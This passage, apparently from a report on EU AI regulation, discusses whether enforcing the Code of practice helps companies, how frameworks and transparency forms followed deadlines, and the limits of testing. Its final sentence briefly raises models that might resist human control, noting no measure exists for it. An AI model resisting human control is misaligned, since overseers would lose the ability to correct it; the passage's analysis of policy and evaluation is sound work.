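Better verification would also help. The open letter that Uuk describes argues that full enforcement would benefit European companies. Enforcement could help those that buy access to models and need to know whether a supplier's claims are true. The benefit is less certain for a small developer like Cedar, because the fixed cost of compliance is a greater burden for it than for its large competitors.

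Duties may also be worth imposing before the methods exist, because companies have little reason to develop expensive tests that nobody requires. Some evidence fits this view. Five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines in the EU and the United States approached. METR adapted its example framework to the final Code within about five weeks of the Code's publication, and Dalerci and colleagues based their transparency questions on the Code's documentation form.

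The timing does not prove that the duties were the cause, since models also became much more dangerous during the same period. The fuller frameworks still sometimes lacked measurable thresholds and independent audits. AISI, which built the Zero Energy cyber range, is a British institute that the EU's rules do not bind. So far, the duties seem to have done more to produce plans, forms and checklists than new tests. A duty can make a company pay for an uplift study because researchers know how to run one, but it does not by itself provide a way to measure whether a model would resist human control.
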